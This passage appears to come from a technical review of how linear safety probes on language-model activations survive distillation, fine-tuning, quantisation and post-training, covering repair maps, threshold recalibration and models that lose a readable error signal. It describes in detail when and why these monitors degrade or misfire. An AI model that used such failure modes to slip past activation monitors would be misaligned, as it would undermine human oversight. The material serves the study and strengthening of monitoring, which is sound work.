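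| Change in the successor | Mean unsafe prompt | Mean safe prompt | Rotation | Base model's probe | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0° | 90% | 90% |
| A new difference appears | (1, 0.58) | (−1, −0.58) | 30° | 90% | 93% |
| The old difference turns | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 30° | 87% | 90% |
| The old difference turns further | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 90° | 50% | 90% |

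In the second row, the classes still differ by as much as before along the first coordinate, and they now differ along the second as well. The base model's probe gives the second coordinate zero weight, so its scores don't change. In the third row, part of the original difference has moved into a direction the probe doesn't measure, so the gap between the average scores shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%, of its former size. The results on real successors look more like the second row, since the transferred probes' performance held steady while the successors' own probes improved. The last row resembles two unrelated models, whose directions are almost perpendicular.

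In both 30° rows, the base model's probe keeps 87% of the class separation that the successor's own probe achieves. For the angles measured in the distilled models, the same formula predicts 82% to 86%, but the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. Transferred probes can exceed the prediction if prompts of the same class vary widely along the new difference, because the successor's own probe then gains little from using it. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it is based on four averages with wide margins of error.

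The angle showed no clear relation to the change in a probe's AUROC. Thirty-eight directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

### Fine-tuning, quantisation and repair

These results don't mean that every probe survives fine-tuning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of linear probe on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in up to twelve ways. Some updates quantised the models, which means storing their numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA to fine-tune them on general instructions, safe behaviour or the removal of personal information.

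After quantisation, only 1.9% of tests showed a loss of at least 5 AUROC points. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% did, depending on how the adapter was applied, and about 14% of probes fell below 70%. Bakker and Louizos likewise found fine-tuning more damaging than quantisation. The loss also depended strongly on what the probe detects. The table covers all updates, two thirds of which involved fine-tuning.

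| Property | Median AUROC before the update | Median change | Share losing at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 84.8% | −8.9 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 94.6% | −2.4 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 98.3% | −1.4 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 99.3% | −0.5 points | 8% |

The last row resolves much of the apparent conflict with Tsatsos, who also trained on XSTest. The two sets of results agree on XSTest, which is the most stable of the four cases. A probe for personal information might have done much worse on the distilled models.

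Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. The updated models still contained the information, but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by fitting a map from the updated model's activations to the original's on paired inputs. In a grid of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by Duan's criterion, which requires regaining half of the lost AUROC or ending above 70%. That criterion is lenient, but probes for personal information, which had lost 13 to 15 points, recovered to 85% or 86% with the best maps, about where they started. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs failed badly, so the repair depended on correct pairing.

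Knowing beforehand which probes an update will damage would save work. Duan trained a model to predict the loss from information available before the update, such as the layer, the property and the shape of the activations. For a family of updates absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen language model, the advantage was small (0.67 against 0.64), which is unsurprising with only two models.

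### Text positions and answer positions

The position in the prompt where a probe reads may also affect how well it keeps working on a successor model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, by having six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and they often ranked the texts in the wrong order. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

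To find where this change occurs, Laubrock ran the same prompts through the base and fine-tuned versions of two models and swapped their activations at chosen positions. From the middle layers onward, swapping activations at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and forms its answer, transferred the change from one version to the other. Swapping activations at the text itself did not, although those activations contributed in the earlier layers of one model. In a separate experiment, training on about 2,000 labelled authorship judgments changed the answers substantially but barely affected probes at the text positions.

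This suggests that a probe that reads the text should keep working after post-training better than one that reads where the model forms its answer. A small comparison by Duan is consistent with this. Over 12 tests, probes on the model's response lost 8.2 AUROC points after an update, while probes on the prompt lost 3.0. If the labels describe the model's own answers, post-training can also make the labels outdated.

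Most of the change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Laubrock had checkpoints from every training stage for two models, and in both the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, and that the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.2 points.

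### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A probe's false-positive rate can change sharply after a model update even when its AUROC barely moves. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed when the model changed. Across 18 tests on public updates, AUROC never moved by more than 0.6 points. But the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.0% to 15.1%.

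A uniform shift in scores is enough to cause this, and it leaves AUROC unchanged. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags 1% of them. If every score then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores, and Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the spread to account for most of the changes they observed.

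The label-free map doesn't reliably solve this problem. When Shire and Kim fitted one by ridge regression, AUROC held up, but in all 27 cases the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5. Running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from their scores worked much better, restoring the target rate in all nine tests of the study's first phase without new labels.

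### Models that lose a signal

All these repairs assume that the target still contains the information. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, argues that some models lose it during training. The signal in question is whether a model predicts the next token worse than its own confidence suggests. Carmichael measured it as follows:

1. For every token in a set of Wikipedia texts, record the model's loss, its confidence (the highest probability it gives to any token) and the length of the activation vector.
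2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from confidence and vector length. A token is positive if its actual loss is higher than predicted.
3. Train a linear probe on one layer's activations to recognise positive tokens.
4. On new tokens, compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, with confidence and vector length held constant.

In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss was 0.51 without these controls and 0.29 with them. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60% of the correlation on average. Probes that detect a model's mistakes may therefore mostly measure its confidence. Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can measure confidence without a probe, so a transferred error detector should have to beat that baseline.

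A stricter control also holds constant the loss predicted by a small neural network that reads the model's final layer. The remaining signal is information that this network can't recover from that layer. The table shows both results for some of the models.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Correlation after controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
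| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 32 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Carmichael considers the signal lost below 0.15, because random and undertrained probes score near or below that level. No layer of the affected models did clearly better, and small neural networks used in place of linear probes reached at most 0.17. A trace of the signal does remain in Pythia-1.4B, where the probe scored higher than all ten probes trained on shuffled labels.

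The signal was present early in training in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which have the same width. It started at about 0.3 in each model and fell below 0.15 partway through. It recovered in Pythia-1B but ended at 0.11 in Pythia-1.4B, even though Pythia-1.4B became the better language model.

### Architecture or training recipe?

The Pythia models are the best evidence that architecture matters, because their developers trained them all on the same text with the same tokenizer, type of optimiser and schedule. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads lost the signal, and the six with other configurations kept it. The third affected run is a second Pythia-1.4B, trained on a deduplicated version of the text.

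If three of the nine runs had lost the signal at random, the chance of it being exactly these three would be 1 in 84. This overstates the evidence somewhat, since the pattern seems to have been found in the same results, and two of the three runs are near copies. The comparison also can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads, because no other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads. Learning rate and batch size also varied with model size.

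Across families, architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model keeps the signal. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width, but only Mistral kept it. The Llama models differ from one another in training as well as shape, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Carmichael therefore treats the comparisons between families as observational. The title is stronger than this evidence supports, and "architecture and training recipe together" would be more accurate. There seems to be no published reply or independent replication yet.

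The loss is also specific to this signal. Tsatsos found that a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the affected models, detects unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 91%. Even for token errors, the practical difference was small. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 12% of all errors in the two affected Llama models and 13% to 15% in the four models that kept the signal. On the smallest GPT-2, this share was 14.9%, compared with an expected 13.0% if the probe had flagged tokens at random.

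### Telling a missing signal from a failed transfer

If a transferred probe does no better than guessing, that result alone doesn't show whether the transfer failed or the target model has no readable signal. Training a second probe on the target itself, with a small set of labels, can often distinguish the two.

| Transferred probe | Target's own probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The transfer succeeded |
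| Fails | Works | The signal is readable, but the transfer failed |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is missing, or the new probe had too few labels or the wrong layer |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too few labels |

The maths probes that failed on GPT-OSS-20B belong in the second row, because a probe trained on that model worked. A better map or different anchors could help here. The third row is harder to interpret, because a shortage of labels can produce the same result as a missing signal.

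Suppose activations vary equally in all 4,096 directions and an ideal linear probe would reach an AUROC of 96%. A probe that uses the difference between the two classes' sample means would then reach about 63% on new examples after training on 50 examples per class, 82% with 500 and 94% with 5,000. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, so probes usually need less data. About 400 prompts were enough for the probes in the XSTest experiments.

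Subtle signals can need far more training data. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Carmichael found that the correlation was close to the level of a lost signal when the probe had fewer than about 400,000 training tokens, and normal when it had more than about 540,000. The low results varied little between random starts, so a narrow margin of error doesn't prove that the probe had enough data. The choice of text also matters, since a probe trained on general web text instead of Wikipedia detected no signal in Qwen2.5-7B, which has a clear one.

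A useful control is to train a probe on the source model with equally few labels. If that probe also fails, the experiment has too few labels to support a conclusion about the target. If it works and the target's probe fails at several layers, the target is much more likely to lack a readable signal. The test set also has to be large enough. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 6 points, so a result of 60% is weak evidence of a signal. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

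This check takes little work when the source model's labels can be reused, and more when the labels describe the target's own behaviour. If the signal is missing, the remaining options are to use the target's output probabilities or to have a second model read the text the target writes.
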